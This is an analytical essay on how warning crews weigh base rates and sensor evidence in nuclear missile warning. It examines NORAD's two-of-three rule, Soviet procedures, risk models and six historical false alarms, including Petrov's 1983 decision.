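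Even a range this wide may be useful to a commander. Hellman, who studies the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, argues that even an order-of-magnitude estimate of the annual risk might help the policy debate, because credible figures differ so much. Officers can also calculate the prior above which an attack is more likely than not. For evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, that prior is 1/(L + 1). If a satellite and a radar both indicate an attack and their combined ratio is 9,801, any prior above about one in 9,800 is enough. An officer who cannot choose a prior between one in 100,000 and one in twenty may still be able to say whether it is above or below one in 9,800.

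## How warning organisations have written crisis expectations into their rules

The Cold War warning organisations described in public sources adjusted for crises through rules that let officers report an attack with confidence on less evidence than they needed in normal times. The organisations did not state a probability of attack. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that US planners wanted to strike Soviet air defences, command centres, missile bases and airfields as soon as warning information allowed. Commanders and intelligence agencies therefore looked for strategic warning, meaning signs that Soviet leaders were preparing a surprise attack.

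### NORAD's two-of-three rule

Bruce Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) is the main account of the US rule. It draws on discussions with US and Russian experts, including Russian launch officers. Blair writes that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way.

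NORAD required two positive indications of an attack, which could come from intelligence or from two kinds of sensor. In peacetime, intelligence gave no sign of an attack, so both kinds of sensor had to report one. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of the indications, so a report from a single sensor was enough. Blair warned that tension and one false alarm could together convince NORAD that the Soviet Union was attacking.

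NORAD also treated an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as an indication of attack, because it worried that sabotage or jamming might be the cause. Together, these rules would allow a high-confidence assessment when no sensor had detected a missile, with intelligence providing one positive indication and a radar outage the other.

Barrett and colleagues, who quote Blair's account in the appendix to their 2013 article, compare strategic intelligence in this scheme to a Bayesian prior. The prior is crude because it has only two values, so a diplomatic rupture that made an attack ten times more likely would lower the standard of evidence as much as a mobilisation that made it ten thousand times more likely.

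It isn't clear how closely Blair's description matches a written rule. His phrase "in effect" suggests he was describing how assessments worked in practice. Barrett and colleagues describe a stricter standard for normal conditions, in which high confidence required a satellite report and confirmation from more than one radar. They cite Marsh's 1985 thesis, *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, from which Hayes took his conference counts. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, as Hayes describes it, measures warning coverage by satellites and radars and gives intelligence no equivalent role. But it mostly governs detection and reporting, while the NORAD commander makes the assessment, so it neither confirms nor refutes Blair's account.

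### What happens when one sensor is enough

Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each produce five false reports a year, each lasting five minutes, and that their errors are independent. A radar report overlaps a satellite report if it starts within five minutes before or after the satellite report starts, which is a ten-minute window. A year has 525,600 minutes, so with five radar reports a year, the chance that one starts in a given window is 5 × 10/525,600, or about one in 10,500. With five satellite reports a year, this gives 0.00048 coincidences a year, or one in about 2,100 years.

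If either sensor is enough, there are ten qualifying false reports a year, about 21,000 times as many. The chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis is 56 percent. The table uses the rate form of Bayes' rule and assumes the system detects nearly every attack. The last row adds 12 unexplained outages a year.

| Evidence required | Qualifying false reports | Risk of attack | Probability that a qualifying report is real |
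|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors | 1 in 2,100 years | 1 in 1,000 a year | 68% |
| Both sensors | 1 in 2,100 years | 1% a week | 99.9% |
| Either sensor | 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.01% |
| Either sensor | 10 a year | 1% a week | 5% |
| Either sensor or an outage | 22 a year | 1% a week | 2% |

Under the two-of-three rule, NORAD would move from the first row to the fourth when a crisis began. The risk of attack would be 520 times higher, but a "high-confidence" assessment would be correct only 5 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in peacetime. It would be as reliable as in peacetime only if the crisis raised the risk of attack by the same factor of 21,000, to about 6 percent a day, a figure few crises could justify.

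NORAD had reasons to accept weaker evidence. If two sensors each detect 90 percent of attacks independently, requiring both to detect an attack would catch only 81 percent, while accepting a detection from either would catch 99 percent. An enemy could also prevent confirmation by jamming or sabotaging one sensor, and waiting for radar takes time.

The figure of 2,100 years holds only if the two systems' errors are independent. If one in twenty of the satellite system's false reports had a cause that also affected the radars, both systems would give false reports at the same time about once every four years. The historical record suggests that such causes were common. In the annual counts that Barrett and colleagues use, NORAD held an average of 143 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. If satellites and radars each caused half of them, and each conference took 3.5 minutes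 to resolve, independent errors would coincide about once in 15 years. The same data imply six Threat Assessment Conferences in those seven years, and Marsh counts six false alarms from 1978 to 1980 alone. Most of the Threat Assessment Conferences must therefore have had a cause that affected both sensors, resulted from a fault further along the warning chain, or been called on one sensor's report.

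### Soviet and Russian procedures

There is less evidence about Soviet and Russian rules. Barrett and colleagues rely mainly on a reference book about Russia's nuclear forces edited by Pavel Podvig. According to the passages they quote, putting the forces on high alert would "probably" switch the battle-management system from routine duty to combat mode. After that, the satellite signal "may not play such a significant role" in activating Kazbek, the communication system for leaders' orders. Neither statement is as definite as NORAD's rule.

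The book is more definite that Russian officers can transmit a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, although the criteria for identifying targets might then be stricter and the tracking time longer. Stricter criteria would partly make up for the lack of confirmation from a second sensor. The book also reports that, in a crisis, Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider a first strike if someone attacks key parts of the warning or command systems. Barrett and colleagues see a parallel with NORAD's treatment of outages, but the Russian rule would apply to an outage only if officers concluded that it was an attack.

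Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, reportedly goes further in using lost communications as evidence. The Soviet Union developed it in the 1980s so that its forces could retaliate after a strike had killed the leadership. According to Barrett, the system would usually be off and leaders would enable it in a crisis. Its sensors detect the light, radioactivity, seismic shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detect one and the links to the national leadership are also down, the system treats this as evidence of a nuclear attack. An officer in a bunker makes the final decision with little other information.

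Western analysts disagree about how much of Perimeter the Soviet Union deployed. Blair thought it had deployed the procedures only partially, while others believe it deployed more of them. The system may also have been meant to make generals less tempted to launch on a warning, by assuring them that they could still retaliate if they waited.

Perimeter requires both a communications failure and an explosion, but one explosion near Moscow could cause the communications failure too. Barrett lists a terrorist bomb, an attack by a third country and a meteorite as possible sources of such an explosion. The meteorite is the least likely of these to matter. About eight meteorites a year explode worldwide with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, so one would explode within 50 kilometres of Moscow about once in 8,000 years, and it would matter only if leaders had switched the system on. Communications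 failures are a more serious concern because heavy traffic and cyberattacks make them more likely in a crisis.

### Counting the same tension twice

A rule that treats intelligence and sensors as separate evidence can count one cause twice. Suppose analysts learn that an adversary has moved its mobile missiles to launch sites, a move that is ten times more probable before an attack than otherwise. A satellite then detects launches, with a likelihood ratio of 99. Starting from a prior of one in a thousand and multiplying the odds by both ratios gives a 50 percent probability of attack.

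But the adversary may be holding an exercise, which would explain the movements and the launches. Once analysts know about the movements, launches are fairly likely with or without an attack. The correct likelihood ratio for the second piece of evidence takes the first as known:

P(launches | attack, movements) / P(launches | no attack, movements)

If this ratio is 2 instead of 99, the probability of attack is 2 percent. Two positive indications would satisfy the two-of-three rule in both cases.

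Double counting can also occur as a report moves up the chain of command. In the earlier example with two serious false alarms a year, a crisis raised the risk of attack from one in a thousand a year to 1 percent a week, and an alarm then had a 21 percent probability of being real. That figure already accounts for the crisis. If a crew reports it and a leader then raises the odds by the same factor of 520 again because of the crisis, the probability becomes 99 percent.

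Words such as "high confidence" make the mistake easier to make, since the crew may have given that assessment only because the crisis rule let them rely on one sensor. A leader who assumed that two sensors had agreed would treat a 5 percent probability as 99.9 percent. If the report named the sensors and stated whether the crisis rule applied, the leader could count the tension only once.

In Barrett's diagram of the routes from a false alarm to a launch, a crisis affects three steps. Minor alarms that the crew cannot resolve in time count as more serious ones, officers may be readier to pass an alarm to national leaders, and leaders may be readier to launch. An estimate of how often accidents happen should include all three effects, because each is a separate step. When estimating whether the present alarm is real, however, an analyst should raise the prior probability of an attack only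 once for the crisis, because the second and third effects are human reactions and provide no further evidence about the adversary.

### Models that separate calm from crisis

Wallace and colleagues built a mathematical model of the sequence from an alarm to a launch. They found that a country would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless it adopted a launch-on-warning posture. They cite evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt one in a serious crisis. Their estimate of a 50 percent chance of a severe false alarm in a lengthy crisis assumes that the crisis has already begun and that this posture is in place.

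Such an alarm may not lead to a launch. If severe alarms arrive at random and leaders launch in response to one in ten, the chance of an accidental war in that crisis is about 7 percent. If they launch in response to half, the chance is 29 percent.

Barrett and colleagues extended this work to calm periods. In their terms, launch under attack requires reports from both satellites and radar, while launch on warning requires a report from only one. They assume that both countries use launch under attack in calm periods and launch on warning in a crisis. Launch on warning gives leaders more time because the decision period begins with the first sensor's report. The table shows the best estimates that Barrett and colleagues took from Wallace's paper, with ranges in brackets.

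| Country warned, and type of missile | Minutes to decide, both kinds of sensor required | Minutes to decide, one kind enough | Alarms still unresolved when one kind is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, intercontinental | 15.25 (8–22.5) | 20.25 (15–25.5) | 0.3% |
| United States, submarine-launched | 0 (0–2.5) | 3.25 (0–5.5) | 40% |
| Russia, intercontinental | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) | 1% |
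| Russia, submarine-launched | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) | 100% |

The last column applies their formula for the share of minor alarms that the crew has not identified as false when the time runs out:

share unresolved = e^(−w/y)

Here w is the time to decide and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm, whose most likely value in the model is 3.5 minutes. At the historical average rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 12 missile display conferences. About five would still be unresolved at the deadline if all of them indicated a submarine attack on the United States, compared with an expected 0.04 if all indicated an intercontinental attack. In the model, only some unresolved alarms reach senior leaders.

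Barrett and colleagues combined these rates with assumptions about how often crises occur and how leaders would respond. The preprint of their article gives the following annual probabilities that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm:

| Assumption about calm periods | Mean | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might respond to a false alarm by launching | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
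| Leaders would never do so outside a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

They assume that the annual chance of a crisis is most likely 2 percent and at most 6 percent, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. On these assumptions, the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, but those hours account for about half of the total risk in the first row. An hour of crisis in the model is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

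The figures also imply roughly one mistaken launch for every three crises, which is very high and depends largely on how the model treats missing evidence. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which leaders had considered a response to a serious false alarm, and those leaders did not launch. Their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three from this case. For crises they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. The estimate is therefore higher for crises only because they had no crisis case in which leaders decided not to launch. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, though they also leave out many possible failures. They advise paying more attention to the ranges than to particular values.

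Checking the results against history doesn't narrow them much. The researchers calculate that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war would justify rejecting an average annual probability above 8 percent, and all of their averages are well below that.

The effect of decision time is easier to trust than the totals because it follows directly from the resolution formula. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median in the second row would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 percent a year. Alarms and crises would be as frequent as before, but crews would have time to resolve many more of the alarms.

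### "Assured" warning for regional missiles

The clearest official text on accepting more false reports is about regional missiles. Hayes notes that STRATCOM's instruction SI 534-16 allows "little room for error" in strategic missile warning, but uses the term "assured" warning for regional missiles, which are reported faster and with less certainty.

The instruction's rules on errors reflect this preference for speed. A theatre crew that releases a false report must send a cancellation at once, while an operator's failure to report a missile that meets the criteria counts as a "mission failure". The Missile Warning Center then checks the theatre reports, identifies known false information and gives users a "worst case" description of what is happening.

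The two standards make sense because the base rates and the consequences differ. In the Iran war, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait reported intercepting ballistic missiles at a rate of 22 a day. At that rate, one false report a day would still have left about 96 percent of reports real, and a false one would usually have sent people to shelters for a while. One false report a day of a nuclear attack on North America would be disastrous. If the weekly risk of attack were 1 percent, only about 0.14 percent of such reports would be real.

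The theatre and strategic systems are formally separate but share satellites and the main control station in Colorado. Army units in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan can also receive satellite data directly and pass warnings to local forces. The instruction stresses identifying each missile's type correctly because the type "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". Hayes recalls that experts in the 1980s took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, which would dampen an error made in one region. He fears that today's more centralised system could amplify such an error within minutes. His concern is hard to check because there are no current public figures on how many events the system detects and dismisses each day.

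## What warning crews assumed about the base rate in past false alarms

Six false alarms between 1960 and 1995 are especially well known. In the best-documented cases, officers rejected the alarm because sensors that were working normally had detected no missiles. A low expectation of attack is among the recorded reasons for disbelief in only two of the six cases, and the officer concerned gave that reason in only one of them. This is thin evidence for popular accounts, which often credit officers with preventing a war by asking whether an attack made political sense.

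The crews' recorded reasons for doubting an alarm are of three kinds. A low-prior argument is that an attack is unlikely at the time. A likelihood argument is that a real attack would look different. A sensor check adds evidence by testing whether a second source of data agrees. A crisis directly weakens only the low-prior argument, so it matters which reasons the crews relied on.

| Alarm | Tension | Low prior | Likelihood argument | Check | Quality of the record |
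|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Moderate | Soviet leader in New York (late retellings only) | No impact points predicted | None recorded | Official history, conflicting retellings |
| Moorestown, October 1962 | Extreme | None recorded | None recorded | No explosion at the predicted time | One main account |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Moderate | None recorded | None at first | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Good |
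| NORAD, June 1980 | High | None recorded | Illogical and inconsistent displays | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Good |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | High | Surprise attack unlikely | Too few missiles | No visual confirmation | Later interviews and memoirs |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Low | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | Disputed |

### Thule and Moorestown

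The radar at Thule had been operating for only five days when it picked up echoes from the moon on 5 October 1960. US-Soviet relations were poor after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May, but the two countries were not in an acute military confrontation. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, an official history (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), records that the system predicted no impact points. Both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. If they did so because the impact points were missing, they were making a likelihood argument, since engineers had designed the radar network to estimate where and when warheads would land.

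The more famous explanation is political. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, and called off the alert on learning that he was at the United Nations in New York. Khrushchev's presence there would be an unusually strong argument for a low prior, since it would hold even when tensions were high. But the source is a popular website, and the official history's short account mentions neither Khrushchev nor the often-quoted 99.9 percent certainty of attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that sources also disagree about the mood at NORAD, with some describing officers calmly checking the system and others a "sense of panic".

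The alarm of 28 October 1962 came on the last morning of the Cuban missile crisis. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, warned NORAD that a nuclear attack would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. They had been running a simulation tape when a satellite appeared on their instruments. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* adds that the satellite came over the horizon in the direction of Cuba, where the Soviet missiles were.

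Nobody is on record as arguing that an attack from Cuba was unlikely, and few people would have found that argument convincing that morning. According to the main account, Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the predicted time of impact passed without any report of an explosion, and the operators then explained their mistake. The absence of an explosion was evidence of a false alarm, but waiting for it would have been too late for Tampa if the missile had been real. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which lists many such mishaps, warns that details differ between sources and follows Sagan where they do. This is the only one of the six alarms that occurred during an acute nuclear crisis, and very little is known about what the officers were thinking.

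### NORAD in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario reached NORAD's live warning display and looked like a mass missile raid. Relations with Moscow had deteriorated over the previous year, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was still more than six weeks away. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation for President Carter. Brown reported that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, likewise describes unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. The display looked just as a real attack should, so a likelihood argument would not have helped staff recognise the false alarm.

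SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that something was wrong. A check showed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes, although ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without him.

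Checking the satellites and radars would have been nearly as effective in a crisis. Suppose a display this convincing appears falsely once in ten years. If the risk of attack is 1 percent per week, the display alone would imply an 84 percent probability of attack. If the satellites and radars together would miss one mass attack in a thousand, the lack of any report from them lowers that probability to 0.5 percent. Even NORAD's crisis rule, which could accept a single sensor, required some sensor to report an attack or fail, and none had done either.

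The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes a more alarming account of the same incident from Robert Gates, later director of the CIA. In Gates's account, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. If Gates is right, Brzezinski believed the alarm until he heard about the other systems, even though he was a senior official who knew the political situation well.

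But the story is second-hand and may combine several incidents. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a night-time call to Odom about a different alarm, on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook an orbiting rocket for a missile. NORAD officers also told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start of the November incident.

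By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and tension was much higher. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The display cleared, then indicated land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something different. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos at random in the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts.

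Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the incident for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They found that all the command posts had dismissed the data within minutes for three reasons, none of which concerned Soviet intentions. The sensors had detected no missiles, the displays did not follow the sequence expected in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The first reason was a sensor check, and the other two suggested that a real attack was unlikely to produce such data.

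Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error recurred. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) called the new information "almost identical" to that of 3 June. This time officers held no Threat Assessment Conference, probably because they had just seen the same failure. SAC's bomber crews still started their engines. SAC had a standing instruction to alert them at any sign of attack. After these incidents, it changed the instruction so that duty officers would usually compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first.

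The Senate report also shows that a Threat Assessment Conference did not always mean officers found the alarm convincing. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer convened one when all the command posts already believed the data were wrong, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. An analyst who counts every conference as a convincing alarm will overestimate the false-alarm rate, and so underestimate the probability that the next convincing alarm is real.

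### Petrov's reasons in September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a US intelligence review that concluded Washington may inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" that year. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty that night at the command centre for the early-warning satellites. A computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

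Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds several reasons in Petrov's account for doubting the alarm. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense period, which is a low-prior argument. He also thought a US attack would involve many more missiles than the display showed. This is a likelihood argument about this particular alarm, and it could count against an attack even if he had thought war was imminent. Finally, he distrusted the system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier and was known to give false alarms. The crew's visual check of the satellite picture did not confirm a launch either, but this was weaker evidence than a radar check would have been, because the picture came from the same satellites as the alarm.

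Distrust of the system concerns the false-alarm rate, so it belongs with the evidence and not with the base rate. A likelihood argument about the number of missiles makes the display less probable if there is an attack, while distrust makes it more probable if there is none. Both lower the likelihood ratio. An invented example shows how much they could have mattered:

| Assumptions about the display | Probability of attack, risk of 1 in 1,000 a year | Probability of attack, risk of 1% a week |
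|---|---|---|
| Every attack would look like this, and one false alarm a year does | 0.1% | 34% |
| Only 1 in 100 attacks would begin with so few missiles | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| As above, but ten such false alarms a year | 0.0001% | 0.05% |

In this example, someone who believed the weekly risk of attack was 1 percent should still have rejected the alarm. The weak point is the assumption about US plans, which Petrov could not have tested against experience. If he had thought that one attack in five would begin with a few missiles, perhaps aimed at command centres, the probability that the alarm was real would rise from 0.5 percent to 9 percent.

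### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norway launched a rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. Relations between Russia and the West were better than at any time during the Cold War. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected the rocket, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes the data as accurate but ambiguous, because the rocket looked to the Russians like a missile from a US submarine.

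Podvig thinks it is probably untrue that President Boris Yeltsin opened the terminal used to authorise a nuclear launch and spent several minutes deciding what to do, as the familiar account has it. That account rests largely on Yeltsin's statement the next day that he had used the terminal to speak to military leaders. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the following day. A Russian news agency had also reported that a missile-defence system shot the rocket down, but it withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no such system in the region.

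The incident is not evidence that good relations made the officers sceptical, because there is no reliable account of their reasoning. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably did not reach the radar operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from that site. Because the rocket was real, a second sensor would not have resolved the alarm, but the notice would have given the crew a harmless explanation.

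### Disagreement about the danger

Podvig concludes that a catastrophic outcome in 1983 was "extremely unlikely" for two main reasons. Other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov, and the General Staff was used to receiving such alarms. Soviet procedures also relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory had confirmed an attack. At most, leaders would have issued a preliminary command that made a launch possible without ordering one.

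Less famous Soviet incidents support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran a training programme during a visit by a senior party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack triggered an alarm that reached the General Staff, and the army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 the system treated the trajectory of a US missile used for calibration as a real one. Nobody started the procedure for a retaliatory launch in either case. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and crews at all but one recognised it as an error.

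US officials also judged that their own false alarms had fallen well short of disaster. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, and Brown found the November 1979 alarm reassuring overall because people had corrected the machine's mistake. As defense secretary, Brown was responsible for the system he was assessing. But the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev's concern was reasonable and warned against complacency.

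Sagan rates the danger higher than Podvig and the Pentagon do, partly because he considers how the 1979 and 1980 alarms might have ended in slightly worse circumstances, while Podvig considers what would probably have happened if Petrov had reported an attack under the procedures of 1983. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that officers could have launched bombers or worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. Even if Podvig is right about 1983, Sagan could still be right about an alarm during a crisis.

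Podvig's conclusion is persuasive for the Soviet system as he describes it, but the evidence is incomplete. He acknowledges that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The lack of evidence that the General Staff considered acting is therefore only weak evidence that it did not. His reassurance also depends on procedures that may have changed. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch, and Podvig warns that a move to launching on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

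### When people expect an attack

According to Podvig, Soviet officers could dismiss false alarms partly because they expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis or conventional war, which gave them a low prior for an attack in normal times. But the same expectation would make an alarm more believable once such a crisis had begun. Borning argued that officers in both superpowers would be less ready to blame a computer for a warning in a time of great tension.

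On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising, US commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Separately, these reports would have meant little, but the crisis made them look like parts of a single Soviet operation.

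Two later cases, neither involving nuclear weapons, show how an expectation of attack can contribute to a fatal mistake. In the first, on 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by military and civilian aircraft. US intelligence had warned of possible Iranian attacks around that weekend. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

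The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one associated it with a military code. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed this partly to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby US frigate, the Sides, judged the aircraft was not a threat.

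The mistake took both a high prior and a false report. Suppose the crew reasonably gave the aircraft a 10 percent chance of being an attacker, and that 80 percent of attackers but only 2 percent of airliners would be descending at that point. The true observation, a climb, would lower the probability of an attack to 2 percent, while the false report of a descent would raise it to 82 percent. With a prior of one in a thousand, the same false report would raise it to only 4 percent. The high prior probably also helped produce the false report, so the crew in effect counted its expectation twice. Bayes' rule assumes that the reported evidence does not depend on what the observer expected.

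Iranian forces made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defences were on alert for an American response. Civilian flights were still leaving Tehran. An air-defence unit near the airport misidentified a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, as a hostile target and fired two missiles, killing all 176 people on board.

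Iran's investigation found that the crew had not realigned its radar after moving, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was flying away from the airport but appeared to be approaching Tehran. The operator could not get a message through to his command centre and fired without the required approval. Canada and Ukraine criticised the investigation as incomplete. If its account is correct, the false evidence came from the equipment, unlike on the Vincennes, and the operator was more likely to accept it because he expected an attack.

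In these cases, a ship's captain or the crew of a missile launcher could fire on their own initiative, and they feared that within seconds or minutes they would lose their ship or fail to protect a city. A nuclear launch would involve more people and at least one senior decision. The aircraft cases are therefore no guide to the probability of a mistaken nuclear launch. They do contradict the claim that knowing the political context protects against false alarms. In both cases, the context gave good reason to expect an attack, but the aircraft was harmless.

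### Limits of the evidence

None of the six nuclear alarms led to a launch, but six cases are too few to show that the risk was low. If each alarm had independently had a 39 percent chance of causing a launch, there would still have been a 5 percent chance that none did. Only the 1962 alarm came during an acute nuclear crisis, and one safe outcome is consistent with almost any probability of launch. Podvig bases his view that the risk in 1983 was low on Soviet procedures, not on the number of alarms that ended safely.

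The six cases are also not a random sample. Hart and Goldwater list four incidents between January 1979 and June 1980 that led to a Threat Assessment Conference. Only the computer errors of November 1979 and June 1980 became famous. The other two involved real objects: the rocket in orbit and four missiles that Soviet troops launched from the Kurile Islands during training. Comparing two kinds of sensor is a poor way to expose a false alarm when there is a real object for both to detect, so a reader who knew only the famous cases from those years might overestimate how well the method works.

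The selection of incidents could bias estimates of the danger in either direction. Writers prefer dramatic incidents, so a typical alarm was probably less dangerous than these six. But governments kept many incidents secret for years. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet ones are now known, but no one outside the Russian government can verify this.

The recorded reasons may not be the decisive ones. Petrov gave the journalist David Hoffman an interview in 2006, more than 22 years after the alarm and long after he had learned that he was right. People with several reasons for a judgement may also be unable to tell which ones they needed. If Petrov had expected war that week, he might still have rejected the alarm because it showed so few missiles, or he might have found a reason why an attack would start with so few.

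All six alarms in the record were false, so a crew that automatically dismissed every warning would have been right each time. The record therefore cannot be used to estimate how often officers who were good at rejecting false alarms would also have rejected a real attack.

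## Missing a real attack because the assumed base rate is too low

Assuming a low base rate helps a warning crew reject false alarms, but it would also make the crew slow to believe a warning of a real attack. The six famous nuclear alarms were all false, so the best evidence comes from conventional attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023, when intelligence services had many signs of an attack and still judged it unlikely.

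### When strong evidence is not enough

Suppose analysts assume that one event in a million is an attack. They then receive a satellite report with a likelihood ratio of 99 and an independent radar report with a ratio of 50. Together the reports multiply the odds of attack by 4,950, but the probability is still only about 0.5 percent. If a crisis has raised the true base rate to one in a thousand, the probability is actually about 83 percent. A crew that still used the peacetime prior would dismiss an alarm that was probably real.

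A large attack can overcome a very low prior because it produces many missile tracks. If each track is only twice as likely in an attack as otherwise, and the tracks are independent evidence, 20 of them multiply the odds of attack by about a million. That raises a prior of one in a million to about 50 percent, and 30 tracks raise it to about 99.9 percent.

But one fault can create many tracks at once. In November 1979, a single test scenario put more than 200 false missiles on NORAD's display. If a shared fault produces the whole pattern with probability f during a harmless event, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/f, however many missiles appear. The table uses a prior of one in a million and an f of one in 10,000.

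| Tracks | Probability of attack, independent tracks | Probability of attack, shared fault possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 51% | 1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 1% |

Only evidence from a source the fault could not have affected will raise the figures in the last column. If a second system with its own computers reports the same raid, and its faults are equally rare, the limit on the combined ratio rises to 100 million and the probability of attack rises to 99 percent.

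Developers can also create a limit accidentally. Suppose they cap a detector's output at 0.999 to prevent overconfidence. With a training prior of one half, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 999. After correction to a prior of one in a million, the detector could never report a probability above 0.1 percent, even during an all-out attack.

### Zero priors

Enough evidence can overcome any prior above zero, even one in a billion, but no evidence can change a prior of zero. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to think it possible that they were mistaken.

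Few analysts would knowingly enter a zero. Software may round a tiny prior down to zero, or estimate it from a period without attacks. A zero can also follow from a rule such as "the adversary will not attack without long-range aircraft":

P(attack) = P(attack | aircraft) × P(aircraft) + P(attack | no aircraft) × P(no aircraft)

The rule sets P(attack | no aircraft) to zero. If analysts are also certain that the adversary has no such aircraft, P(aircraft) is zero, and so is P(attack). They have ruled out an attack without writing down a probability, and they will need some other explanation for any troop movements they see.

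### Low priors and entrenched expectations

An analyst with a low prior can still interpret each report correctly and will change their mind if enough reports arrive. An entrenched expectation is harder to correct because it changes how the analyst interprets the reports.

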